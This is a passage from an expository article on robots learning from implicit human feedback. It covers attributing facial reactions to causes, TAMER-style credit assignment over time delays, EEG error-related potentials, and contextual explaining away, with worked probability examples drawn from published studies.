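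It can set a threshold, discard any reaction whose probability of being about the robot falls below it, and learn from the rest as if they were certainly about the robot. Or it can weight its learning, moving its estimate only part of the way towards what it would conclude if A were certain. If the probability of A is 0.71, it goes 71% of the way. Or it can average over the causes, working out what it should believe about the cup under each cause and combining the answers in proportion to their probabilities:

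P(D | x) = P(D | x, A) · P(A | x) + P(D | x, O) · P(O | x)

In the cup example the results are as follows.

| How the robot treats the grimace | Probability of dislike, gaze on robot | Gaze elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is about the robot | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Discards it if P(A) is below 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Weights the update by P(A) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Averages over both causes | 0.56 | 0.27 |

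Weighting and averaging agree here because the example assumes that if something else caused the grimace, the robot learns nothing about the cup and its estimate stays at 0.2. That isn't quite realistic, since a person who dislikes the placement is more likely to react to it. Suppose the prior for A is 0.5 if she dislikes the placement and 0.25 if she doesn't, which still averages to 0.3. If she now grimaces while looking elsewhere, weighting gives a probability of dislike of 0.31 and averaging gives 0.26. The results differ because only averaging takes into account that, if her grimace was about something else, she didn't react to the cup, which is mild evidence that she doesn't mind its placement.

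Averaging is therefore the correct calculation if the model is right, and weighting approximates it. The approximation is useful for robots that keep a single best guess about the person's wishes instead of a full probability distribution. The scaled update for pushes is one such approximation. Bobu and colleagues first sum over both values of r, and the scaling appears when they solve for the most probable preferences.

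Thresholds cause more trouble because a reaction just above the threshold has its full effect and one just below it has none, although the robot is almost equally unsure about both. They also discard weak evidence that would add up over time. Suppose the owner grimaces at the shelving ten evenings in a row, each time while looking elsewhere. The thresholding robot ignores every grimace, so its probability of dislike stays at 0.2. The averaging robot multiplies its odds of dislike by about 1.46 each time and ends at a probability of 0.92.

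Keeping weak evidence has some experimental support. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated or physical robot learned using signals decoded from people's brain activity.

 

Learning succeeded even for people whose brain signals the decoder read less accurately, and the robots kept closer to the ideal paths than robots that learned from sparse rewards alone. But while noise from a weak decoder may cancel out over many trials, mistakes about the cause of a reaction often don't. If the owner grimaces every evening because of a sore tooth, the averaging robot treats ten grimaces as ten separate pieces of evidence about the cups, although they share one cause that its model leaves out. Its estimate of 0.92 is then far too high. The best argument for a threshold is that it limits the damage from repeated irrelevant reactions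 when the model is wrong, though it discards useful evidence when the model is right.

A threshold can also bias what the robot learns if the reactions it discards differ from those it keeps. Suppose 100 people react to a robot's work, half of them pleased and half displeased. 80% of the pleased people look at the robot, but only 40% of the displeased people do, because the rest are looking at the mess it made. If the robot keeps only the reactions of people who look at it, it will keep 40 pleased reactions and 20 displeased ones, and conclude that two-thirds of reactions are favourable. Averaging would not remove this bias unless the robot also accounted for displeased people's tendency to look away.

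Most people do not seem to average over the possible causes. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, gave 146 people a similar task with flashes and noises, and could classify the strategies of 110 of them with confidence. Only 18 averaged, and 10 always picked the more likely cause. The other 82 behaved as if they picked a cause at random in proportion to its probability. A robot has no reason to copy this, because averaging minimizes the squared error of the final estimate and picking the more likely cause minimizes mistakes about the cause, while picking at random does neither. For example, if a light is green 70% of the time, someone who always predicts green will be right 70% of the time, but someone who predicts green on a random 70% of trials will be right only 58%.

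### When one error costs more than the other

A designer who does use a threshold has to decide where to put it. Let c_F be the cost of false attribution, c_M the cost of missed feedback, and p the probability that the reaction is about the robot. Learning from the reaction has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_F, and discarding it has an expected cost of p · c_M. Learning is the better choice when

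p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If false attribution is three times as bad as missed feedback, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the robot should discard even the grimace that the owner made while looking at it. If missed feedback is nine times as bad as false attribution, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the robot should learn even from the grimace she made while looking elsewhere. Elkan derives a general version of this rule and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer.

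Whether it is worse to mistake an unrelated reaction for feedback or to miss real feedback depends on what the robot is doing. If a robot brings someone bitter medicine and takes their grimace at the taste as a reason to stop, the mistake could be dangerous. If the robot is handling a cup on a shelf, missed feedback may be the greater worry. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) notes that the harm from ignored robot errors accumulates and becomes harder to repair.

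Often, though, the robot shouldn't apply a threshold to the cause of a grimace, because it can usually decide where to put the cup without settling what the cause was. That decision depends on the probability that she dislikes the placement. The robot can keep its estimates as probabilities and apply a threshold only when it has to act. It can then use different thresholds for different actions while learning from the same evidence.

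### Asking

The robot can also ask. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes this choice in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

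The same reasoning applies to the cup. Suppose the robot's penalty is 1 for moving a cup the owner was happy with, 1 for leaving a cup she dislikes, and 0.3 for asking, because asking interrupts her. Suppose also that she answers truthfully and the robot then does what she wants.

| Robot's probability of dislike | Expected cost of moving the cup | Of leaving it | Of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
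| 0.71 (assumes the grimace is about the robot) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.30 | Move it |
| 0.56 (averages, gaze on robot) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.27 (averages, gaze elsewhere) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Leave it |

The robot that treats every grimace as feedback is overconfident, so it rates moving the cup without asking as slightly better than asking. The averaging robot asks only when her gaze suggests that the cup may be the problem. If she is draining a pan of boiling pasta, the penalty for asking might rise to 0.45, and the averaging robot should then move the cup without asking. It could also wait, since Horvitz recommends considering whether to delay an interruption until it would be less distracting.

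If the robot asks "Was that about the cup?" and she says yes, it learns what she was reacting to, but the probability that she dislikes the placement is still only 0.71, because she sometimes grimaces at placements she doesn't mind. Asking "Is the cup all right there?" addresses directly whether she minds the placement. In *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*, Candon (2023) proposes that a robot that suspects a negative reaction could ask whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. Candon adds that asking for feedback after every action would be annoying and distracting.

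The robot could also use the person's answers to estimate the probabilities in the cup example. Each answer identifies what one grimace meant, so with enough answers the robot could learn how often this person grimaces at its work and how often at other things.

### An experiment with reminders

A robot can also ask for feedback in general, rather than about a particular reaction. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested such reminders with 72 people who played Space Invaders beside a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Players pressed the up arrow for "good job" and the down arrow for "bad job" while controlling their own spaceship. The experimenters excluded one person who pressed the feedback keys continuously. They told players that the robot would use their feedback to improve in future but would not change its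 play during the session.

Each person played six games. In the first two, the robot cleared its own side of the screen and then waited. In the third and fourth, it crossed to the player's side three times to help, and announced the first crossing aloud. In the last two, it helped only after clearing its own side. The robot reminded players to give feedback once in each of the two middle games. The reminder came before the first crossing for half of the players and after the robot had returned for the other half. Some players heard "Remember to give feedback so I am a better player!" and others heard "Remember to give feedback so we are a better team!"

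Reminding people before the change worked better. In the ten seconds after the reminder, players used the feedback keys at a rate of 22 presses a minute if it came before the crossing and 12 if it came after. They also responded sooner to the early reminder, after 3.2 seconds on average compared with 6.4 for the late one. The researchers had expected people to respond faster when they had already seen the new behaviour. They suspect the early reminder drew players' attention to what the robot was about to do, whereas nothing new followed the late one.

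Every player got reminders, so the experiment had no group that played without them throughout. The closest substitute is to compare players during the ten seconds after the point where the early reminder came. The robot's spaceship behaved the same way for everyone during that time, but only half of the players had just heard a reminder. Those players gave feedback at 22 presses a minute and the others at 7. This comparison is fairly convincing, but the two groups already differed in how much feedback they gave in the first two games, before anyone had heard a reminder. The researchers adjusted for this using four other measures, such as how often people pressed the keys in the tutorial, but they chose those measures after noticing the difference.

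The effect was brief. Timing made no significant difference to the rate of feedback over whole games, during the robot's later crossings, or at the end of the last two games. The second reminder also produced less feedback than the first (14 presses a minute compared with 20).

Hearing "we" instead of "I" did not change how much feedback players gave, but those who heard "we" agreed more strongly that their feedback was helpful (5.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). They also liked the robot's behaviour more and found it less annoying (1.8 against 2.4). They rated the robot as more proficient, even though it played the same way in both groups.

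Candon and colleagues measured only the amount of feedback, and more feedback is not necessarily better. A reminder is itself a possible cause of what the person does next. Someone who presses "good job" three seconds after a robot has asked for feedback may be judging its play or just doing as it asked. In the two-cause model, the robot has made O more likely by speaking. Thirty percent of the players said they sometimes gave feedback randomly, and 83.5% of all feedback was positive, so the robot may learn less from the extra presses than one would expect from their number.

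The study also did little to measure how disruptive interruptions are. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, notes that giving explicit feedback can add mental effort, break the flow of work and draw people's attention away from their own tasks. The four groups of players did not differ significantly in how distracting or difficult they found giving feedback, but they all heard the same number of reminders, so the comparison cannot show how distracting the reminders were. Players also heard only two reminders in a session of about 35 minutes. A kitchen robot that asked about every ambiguous grimace would interrupt far more often, possibly while the person was holding a knife.

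## Timing: which action a reaction follows

In the cup example, the robot had done only one thing that its owner could be reacting to. A robot clearing a table may move a plate, a glass and a fork within a few seconds. If its owner then grimaces, the robot can correctly infer that she is reacting to its work but link the grimace to the wrong object.

A robot can't assume that a person is reacting to its most recent action. People take time to notice an event, judge it and respond, and by then the robot may have started another action. They also react early. Someone who sees a robot's elbow swinging towards a wine glass may wince before it reaches the glass, and the wince is about the robot even if the arm stops in time. People may also react to a series of actions, for example by sighing when the robot sets off on its third trip to fetch one spoon.

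Cui and colleagues measured this spread in their recordings of people watching a simulated taxi. Two of the researchers marked when each smile, frown, nod or other gesture began, without seeing the game, and the team compared these times with the taxi's successes and crashes. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, most often by about 1.5 seconds. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. If a robot acts once a second, each reaction could therefore be about any of six or seven actions, including two or three that the robot hasn't taken yet when the reaction begins.

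### How TAMER shares out credit

The standard way to handle delay comes from TAMER, the method that Li and colleagues later used with faces. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for explicit feedback. A trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback that action a would get in situation s, and it usually takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up expected future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered long-term effects. The agent must still work out which recent action a key press was for, a problem known as credit assignment.

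In the game Tetris this was easy, because the agent placed less than one piece a second and each press could count towards the latest piece. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate each one. There Knox and Stone split the credit for each press among recent actions. If action i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

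cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ,

where f is the probability density of the trainer's delay. The credit is the probability that the press was for that action, and the credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, f was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Knox and Stone always set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot respond any faster.

In this example, which uses invented times, the robot's spaceship in Space Invaders moves left, shoots and moves right, and the player presses "good job" while it is still moving right. The uniform density is 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside the 0.4-second window, so an action's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent there. The last column of the table uses a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28, starting at 0.2 seconds, which rises quickly and then tails off.

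| Action | Seconds before the press | Seconds inside the uniform window | Credit, uniform | Credit, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Shoots | 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Moves right | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Anything earlier | more than 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

For the same player and game, the most likely target is the shot under the uniform distribution but the move to the left under the gamma distribution.

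The agent then compares the feedback h with the weighted average of its predictions,

error = h − Σᵢ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

and corrects each prediction in proportion to the error and to that action's credit. Say it stores one number per action, starts them all at 0, counts the press as +1 and uses a step size of 0.2. Under the uniform distribution, its prediction for shooting rises by 0.10 and its predictions for the two moves by 0.05 each.

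So the agent also learns a little about two moves that the player may not have cared about. This can correct itself over many presses. If she always praises shots and the moves around them vary, shooting gets half the credit every time while the rest is spread across different moves. But if the ship always moves left just before it shoots, some of the praise for shooting will keep going to that move. The error is worse if a player always takes 0.8 seconds to respond, because a brief action she wants to praise will fall outside the uniform window and later actions will get all the credit.

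Credits that add up to 1 also leave nothing for causes other than the agent. That is mostly reasonable when people press a key to rate the agent, but not when a robot reads their faces. A robot that reads faces could multiply each credit by the probability that the reaction is about its work. In the cup example, that probability was 0.71 when the owner was looking at the robot. With the uniform credits above, shooting would then get about 0.36 and each move about 0.18, leaving 0.29 for other causes. The delay distribution would also have to give some probability to negative delays, to allow for a wince that comes before the crash. The robot would then have to wait to see what it does next before assigning the credit.

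Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which on average did better than a standard learning algorithm tuned to learn quickly. Over the first five episodes, they also beat a version tuned for longer training, but after that the two performed about equally. Knox and Stone didn't test the same agent without shared credit, so these results support TAMER as a whole but don't show how much sharing credit helped.

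Later researchers have chosen very different delay distributions. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which uses a neural network to predict feedback, one group of trainers taught an agent the video game Bowling with a uniform distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds, a window about nine times as wide as the one for Mountain Car. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of tone of voice, uses a gamma distribution and multiplies the reward itself by each action's credit, so an action that deserves +1 but gets half the credit is taught as worth 0.5. Under Knox and Stone's rule, by contrast, an agent that already predicts +1 for every recent action has no error to correct. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes both rules and notes that the best distribution is still unclear and largely unexplored.

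### Late, missing and misread signals

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how much late and missing feedback harms learning. They used a simulated person, whose timing they could control, and two small grid games, a maze and a taxi game. The simulated person approved of moves that brought the agent closer to its goal and disapproved of the others. This feedback came at once with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The agent wasn't given these probabilities and treated the three delays as equally likely. The researchers also varied how often feedback came, and in some runs they stopped it after 30 episodes.

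In the maze, a learner that added the feedback to the game's own rewards beat a learner without feedback, but only when there was no delay.

DQN-TAMER keeps two estimates apart. Q predicts the long-term reward from the game, Ĥ predicts the person's feedback, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · Ĥ(s, a).

Both weights start at 1. The weight on human feedback, α_h, shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves roughly every 6,900 steps. The agent relies on the person early in training and on the game later. It outperformed the other methods and kept improving after the feedback stopped, while Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback, stagnated.

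Missing feedback did less damage here because the agent had another source of reward, which a household robot often lacks.

Real faces were used only in a demonstration, in which a small wheeled robot learned to drive through a physical maze with a camera pointed at a person's face. The software counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned the maze. If these mistakes are random, that isn't surprising, because they reduce the average signal for a good move only from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A consistent timing error, such as always crediting the move after the right one, wouldn't average out.

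### EMPATHIC: learning from the faces of taxi watchers

EMPATHIC, the taxi experiment described earlier, followed two years later. Cui and colleagues replaced fixed rules such as "happy means good" with a mapping that a neural network learned from the faces of 17 people, whose pay depended on the taxi's earnings. Each person watched three episodes. The taxi headed for a random passenger, roadblock or parked car, then picked a new target after reaching it. It sometimes switched targets on the way, because the researchers thought that breaking people's expectations would provoke more reactions.

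Software measured head position and facial action units, a standard coding of visible muscle movements such as raising the outer brow, and merged neighbouring video frames into blocks. For each event, the network used a window of blocks to estimate the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. An automated search for the best window included windows that began up to 2.8 seconds before the event. The selected window began with the event's own block and included the next 12. The system therefore couldn't evaluate an event until some time after it, and it used little information from before the event, although its measure of head motion included some earlier movement. This doesn't show that early reactions are uninformative, because the dataset was small and the search adjusted many other settings at the same time.

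Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events. This is evidence against treating every smile as approval, as the maze robot did.

The system started by treating the six possible rankings of the three objects as equally likely. It updated their probabilities after each event and chose the most probable ranking as its estimate of what the person wanted. On episodes held back from training, it did better than chance (p = 0.0024). The researchers also tried a similar task themselves. After a correction for multiple tests, only the best of the six judges, who had the rank correlation of 0.57 mentioned earlier, did significantly better than chance.

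The team then tried the system live on ten new people, for one episode each. The taxi used their facial expressions to update its ranking and change its route as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would, and in seven the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to the best behaviour. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes. They didn't pay these observers or let them practise driving, which may have weakened the reactions. A random policy is also easy to beat. Still, the result is evidence that spontaneous facial expressions can guide an agent while it is acting, even when they come from people whose faces are new to it.

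Besides relying on observers' full attention, as noted earlier, Cui and colleagues assume that people react to what the agent has just done or is about to do. They don't model other influences, such as changes in what people expect of it. (Other events in the same few seconds are a problem in their own right.)

The game also made the timing easier than it would be in a home. The software registered exactly when the taxi reached an object, and uneventful steps often separated these moments. The researchers also tried training the network to judge every step, for example by predicting whether each move was the best available. These models did no better on new data than always guessing the average. The researchers suggest this is probably because two neighbouring steps have almost the same window of facial data but different correct answers.

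### When the action outlasts the window

Cui and colleagues also applied the mapping to a real robot arm. Fourteen of the 17 observers watched it sort objects, and each saw seven of eight prepared movements. They earned $2 for each can that the arm put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else.

A window that suited the taxi was too short for the arm's task. The arm received a new command every 25 milliseconds, but the researchers suspected that people were reacting to larger actions, such as picking up a box and putting it in the bin. A movement could last almost 20 seconds, or nearly 800 commands. TAMER's window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would cover only 16 of them. Dividing credit among 16 tiny changes in motor force makes little sense if the viewer is thinking "that's the wrong box". Much of the relevant reaction may also come outside the window, while the arm is still carrying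 the box.

The researchers therefore had the network score every moment of a movement as positive or negative, then averaged the scores over the whole movement and across all the viewers. The resulting ranking of the eight movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). That is a good result for a network trained on a taxi game, but it was trained on the same people's faces, and the ranking pooled several viewers, whereas a robot at home may have only one.

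Averaging also discards the timing. One of the eight movements, which involved a red bottle and then a can, had the highest average score, but the robot cannot learn from that score what people thought of how it handled the bottle. In a task that takes an hour, such as cooking dinner, a single average would be almost useless. Simply lengthening the window doesn't help, because a long window mixes reactions to several actions.

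It would probably work better to share the credit among units of behaviour that a person would recognize. Cui and colleagues give the example of dividing the arm's behaviour into reaching, grasping, transferring, placing and retracting, though their algorithm didn't use this division. They point out that the right judgement can change from one unit to the next, as when the robot reaches for the wrong object, which is bad, and then backs away from it, which is good. The credit formula would still apply, with the times marking the start and end of each unit instead of each motor command. The robot would need to know which units the person has in mind, and these may differ between someone waiting for the table to be cleared and someone worried about the glasses.

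No delay distribution helps when a person discovers the result much later. If a robot puts the scissors in the wrong drawer on Monday and its owner finds out on Thursday, her annoyance follows hundreds of unrelated actions. Knox and Stone leave such cases, where the behaviour is hidden or its results come late, to future work.

Since EMPATHIC, several researchers have worked on detecting a robot's errors quickly. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), participants believed that they had programmed a robot to move wooden blocks. They first practised with a robot that made no mistakes, so they knew what it should do by the time it dropped a block. Software logged their facial action units throughout. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* reports the time from an error to its detection as a measure of success, whether the system picks up a remark,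 a facial reaction or an explicit report. Parreira and colleagues cite *"Bad Idea, Right?"* (2024), which instead explores whether people's reactions beforehand can predict how an action will turn out.

### Brain signals

The brain's response to an error has much tighter timing than a frown. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a typical response as a dip about 80 milliseconds after an error, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. These error-related potentials are involuntary, so they count as implicit feedback when the robot makes the error.

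A narrow time window contains fewer events that could have caused a reaction. Suppose things unrelated to the robot catch a cook's attention six times a minute, at random moments. The chance of at least one occurring within 6.4 seconds, the spread that Cui and colleagues found for faces, is about 47%. Within 0.3 seconds, it is about 3%. But when two events fall in the same window, the timing can't show which of them caused the response. Achanccaray and colleagues note that people produce error-related potentials in response to their own mistakes as well as those of a machine or another person.

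The response is also timed to the moment when a person perceives an error, which may come some time after the robot makes it. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button when they noticed a wrong turn. The researchers aligned the recordings of errors with the button press, because awareness of an error isn't strictly tied to the outside event. They aligned the other recordings with the agent's arrival at a junction, so their software may have partly learned to distinguish pressing a button from not pressing one. A standard decoder was less accurate when a tone contradicted what people saw (77%) than when it agreed (84%).

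Sometimes an experiment adds a second event that viewers may react to. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of a surgical training robot, small lights helped viewers without medical training tell good actions from poor ones. According to the paper, the lights may have influenced the viewers' brain responses.

Two studies from 2025 used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. The researchers simulated live feedback by replaying EEG recorded earlier from 12 people as they watched a different robot. Software estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error and converted p into a reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* uses 1 − p, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) uses 0.5 − p. Both add this to a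 sparse reward that covers only success and collisions.

| Study | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Humans and Robots* | Sparse reward only | 0.00 |
| | Sparse reward and brain signals | 0.39 |
| | Detailed reward designed by hand | 0.54 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sparse reward only | 0.22 |
| | Brain signals with weight 0.3 | 0.37 |
| | Brain signals with weight 0.5 | 0.14 |

Brain signals helped in both studies, but too much weight on them did harm in the second. Kim and colleagues think heavy weighting amplified the noise in the signals and made the arm overcautious, since it had the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5. In the first study, 0.7 was the best of the three weights tested, but the two studies turn p into a reward differently, so their weights are hard to compare. Success rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.45 for the success rate of 0.37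 in the table.

Both studies cite *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) for the recordings. Participants pressed an arrow key to show where a square had appeared, and a Nao robot turned its head towards the square or away from it. Ehrlich and Cheng used EEG to distinguish correct turns from incorrect ones with an average accuracy of 69.0% across 11 people, compared with 90.6% when a cursor on a screen replaced the robot. They advise against reusing a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it.

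The two arm studies pair recorded responses to one robot's behaviour with the movements of a different robot, the arm. Neither paper explains how the recordings were matched to the arm's good and bad movements. Because the simulation linked each response to a movement in advance, the studies provide little evidence about whether a robot could work out which of its movements a person was judging.

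Live tests are harder. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, a robot began to sort an object and changed its choice if an observer's EEG indicated a mistake. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that live performance was around chance, but that results were better when the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) reports a system that monitored the EEG continuously while people steered a robot's hand. Occasionally the hand stopped and rose by itself, and the system returned control to the person when it detected an error response. A continuous detector doesn't need to know in advance when an error will happen, but these participants had already seen the only kind of error they should expect.

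Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 laboratory studies of people collaborating with robots and found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. Hard mental arithmetic weakened the response to a robot's unexpected stops in one study, and boredom had a similar effect in another. A robot that relied on these signals could therefore miss feedback when its owner was busy with a complicated recipe or bored with watching it.

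## Context: what else was happening

Timing narrows down what a person may be reacting to, but often leaves more than one candidate. Suppose a robot puts a cup on the shelf just as a pan of milk boils over, and a second later the cook frowns. Both events fall inside any reasonable time window. To choose between them, the robot needs information about the *context* of the frown, which includes the robot's recent actions, what the cook was doing and what else happened nearby.

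The robot's own actions are the easiest part of the context to record, because the robot issued the commands. A log of them can rule out some causes of an expression. If the robot has been in its dock for ten minutes, the frown can't be about how it just handled a cup, though it could be about the dishes it hasn't washed. The cook's actions and other events are harder to record because the robot has to sense them.

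Evidence of another cause seldom rules the robot out, but it makes the robot a less likely cause. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. The two-cause model assumed that exactly one thing caused each reaction, while a slightly richer model lets several causes contribute. Let D be 1 if the cook dislikes where the cup is and 0 if she doesn't, and let B be 1 if the milk has boiled over and 0 if it hasn't. Then, with invented numbers,

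P(frown) = 1 − (1 − 0.02) · (1 − 0.3D) · (1 − 0.6B).

Each bracket is the chance that one possible cause does not make her frown. A badly placed cup makes her frown 30% of the time, milk boiling over does so 60% of the time, and she frowns for no visible reason 2% of the time. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she dislikes the placement, and milk boils over on 5% of such occasions.

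| What the robot knows about the stove | Probability of dislike after the frown |
|---|---|
| Nothing boiled over | 0.80 |
| The milk boiled over | 0.23 |
| It can't see the stove | 0.63 |

When the robot detects that the milk has boiled over, the frown barely changes its estimate. A robot that can't see the stove estimates 0.63 whether or not the milk boils over, which is somewhat too low on ordinary evenings and far too high when it does. Better face-reading software wouldn't help, because the frown is the same in all three rows.

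Sometimes the relevant context is what the robot has just said. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), a small robot photographed 40 people. Before each photo it took four actions, which could include telling a joke, turning its head away from the person or telling them to smile. A smile after a joke may be feedback on the joke, but if the robot has just told the person to smile, it probably shows only that they heard the instruction.

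The person's performance matters too. Candon reports in her dissertation that, in the experiment with feedback reminders, four of the 72 players wrote that they had praised the robot when it was playing better than they were. To interpret that praise, the robot would need to track the player's game as well as its own. Candon also includes some people outside the interaction in its social context. If a robot leads a visitor into an office where two other people are working, it can matter whether those two are watching.

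### Predicting which kind of help people preferred

The Space Invaders study that produced the clip of the lost life also tested whether context improves predictions about people. Candon and colleagues recruited 360 people online and kept 194, excluding those who withdrew, had a poor connection or supplied too little webcam footage. Each person played two games with a co-player. In one, the co-player helped early, crossing to the player's side twice while enemies remained on its own side. In the other, it helped late, crossing only after clearing its own side. Afterwards, 116 people said they preferred the late style, 50 preferred the early style and 28 had no preference.

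The researchers trained four standard kinds of classifier to predict these answers. Each time, they trained on 193 people and tested on the one left out. They scored the predictions with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For the answer "late", precision is the share of the classifier's "late" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share it identifies of the people who preferred the late style. Candon and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the three answers. A program that always predicts "late" has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1 for that answer, which gives an F1 of 0.75. It scores 0 for the other two answers, so its average is 0.25, even though its prediction is correct for 60% of the people.

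The classifiers started with survey answers given after each game, such as how annoying the co-player was. The nonverbal data covered head position, gaze and 17 facial muscle movements. The game data included scores, lives left and how often each ship crossed the screen. The personal details included age, personality and gaming habits.

| Classifier | Survey answers only | With nonverbal signals | Best score with more context | What that context was |
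|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Game data |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | Game data and personal details |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Game data and personal details |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Personal details |

Nonverbal signals improved the predictions of three classifiers but worsened those of the fourth, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of the most similar people. The researchers suspect that outliers skewed its predictions, since nonverbal reactions vary greatly, or that it had too many measurements for so few people.

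The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because each score is the best of many attempts. The paper describes four ways to prepare the survey answers and 20 ways to prepare the nonverbal data. If the researchers tried every combination, the 0.50 is the best of 4 scores and the 0.56 is the best of 80. Some of the difference could be luck. The study also didn't include a classifier that used nonverbal signals alone, so it doesn't show how well a robot would do without surveying people about whether they liked its behaviour.

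The column for nonverbal signals may already include some context. Three of the four basic ways of arranging the nonverbal data used the game log to compare the player's expressions during the co-player's visits with those at other times.

Most importantly, the study predicts overall preference, not the cause of any reaction. The game data were totals for a whole game, so a classifier could learn that a player had lost three lives but not that she looked upset just after losing one. So the rise from 0.56 to 0.60 can't have come from matching expressions to individual events. It may simply mean that people's preferences depended on how the game had gone.

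Zhang and colleagues' study of a robot photographer comes closer to single reactions. Participants rated each of the robot's moves from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. A neural network predicted these ratings from the robot's move and the participants' faces, gaze and head movements. Its skill predictions were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than if it had always predicted the average rating. Its predictions for the other two qualities were not significantly better than always predicting the average. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a network given only the robot's move. A robot that turns away from its subject is photographing badly regardless of the subject's expression, so the network may have predicted skill partly from the move alone.

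### Faces that fade

Context includes the history of the interaction, because people may react less to a robot as they get used to it. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) released two datasets for studying this. One covers the 72 people who played Space Invaders beside the Nao robot, and the other covers the 40 people who sat for the robot photographer. The paper compares four datasets of reactions to robots or other agents, and only the Space Invaders dataset records the person's face, moves and button presses along with the robot's moves and the state of the game.

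As described earlier under missed feedback, expressions weakened over the six games, perhaps partly because the robot had changed its strategy. In the photographer data, the total strength of people's facial movements also declined slightly over 24 moves, though the trend was weaker than in the games. The decline was statistically significant, but the number of moves so far explained little of the variation. Within each run of four moves before a photo, expressions grew stronger. A robot therefore can't correct for fading by applying a fixed adjustment per minute.

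A blank face late in an interaction is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a blank face at the start. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the first few minutes a person frowns at 50% of the placements she dislikes and 5% of the others, and that an hour later these rates have fallen to 20% and 2%. At both times a frown is ten times as likely when she dislikes a placement, so it is equally strong evidence of dislike. If the probability of dislike starts at 0.2, a frown raises it to 0.71 at either time, but a blank face lowers it to 0.12 early on and only to 0.17 later.

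The error compounds with each blank face. If the robot sees ten blank faces late in the session but still uses the early rates, it will put the probability of dislike at about 0.04%, when the correct rates would give about 3%.

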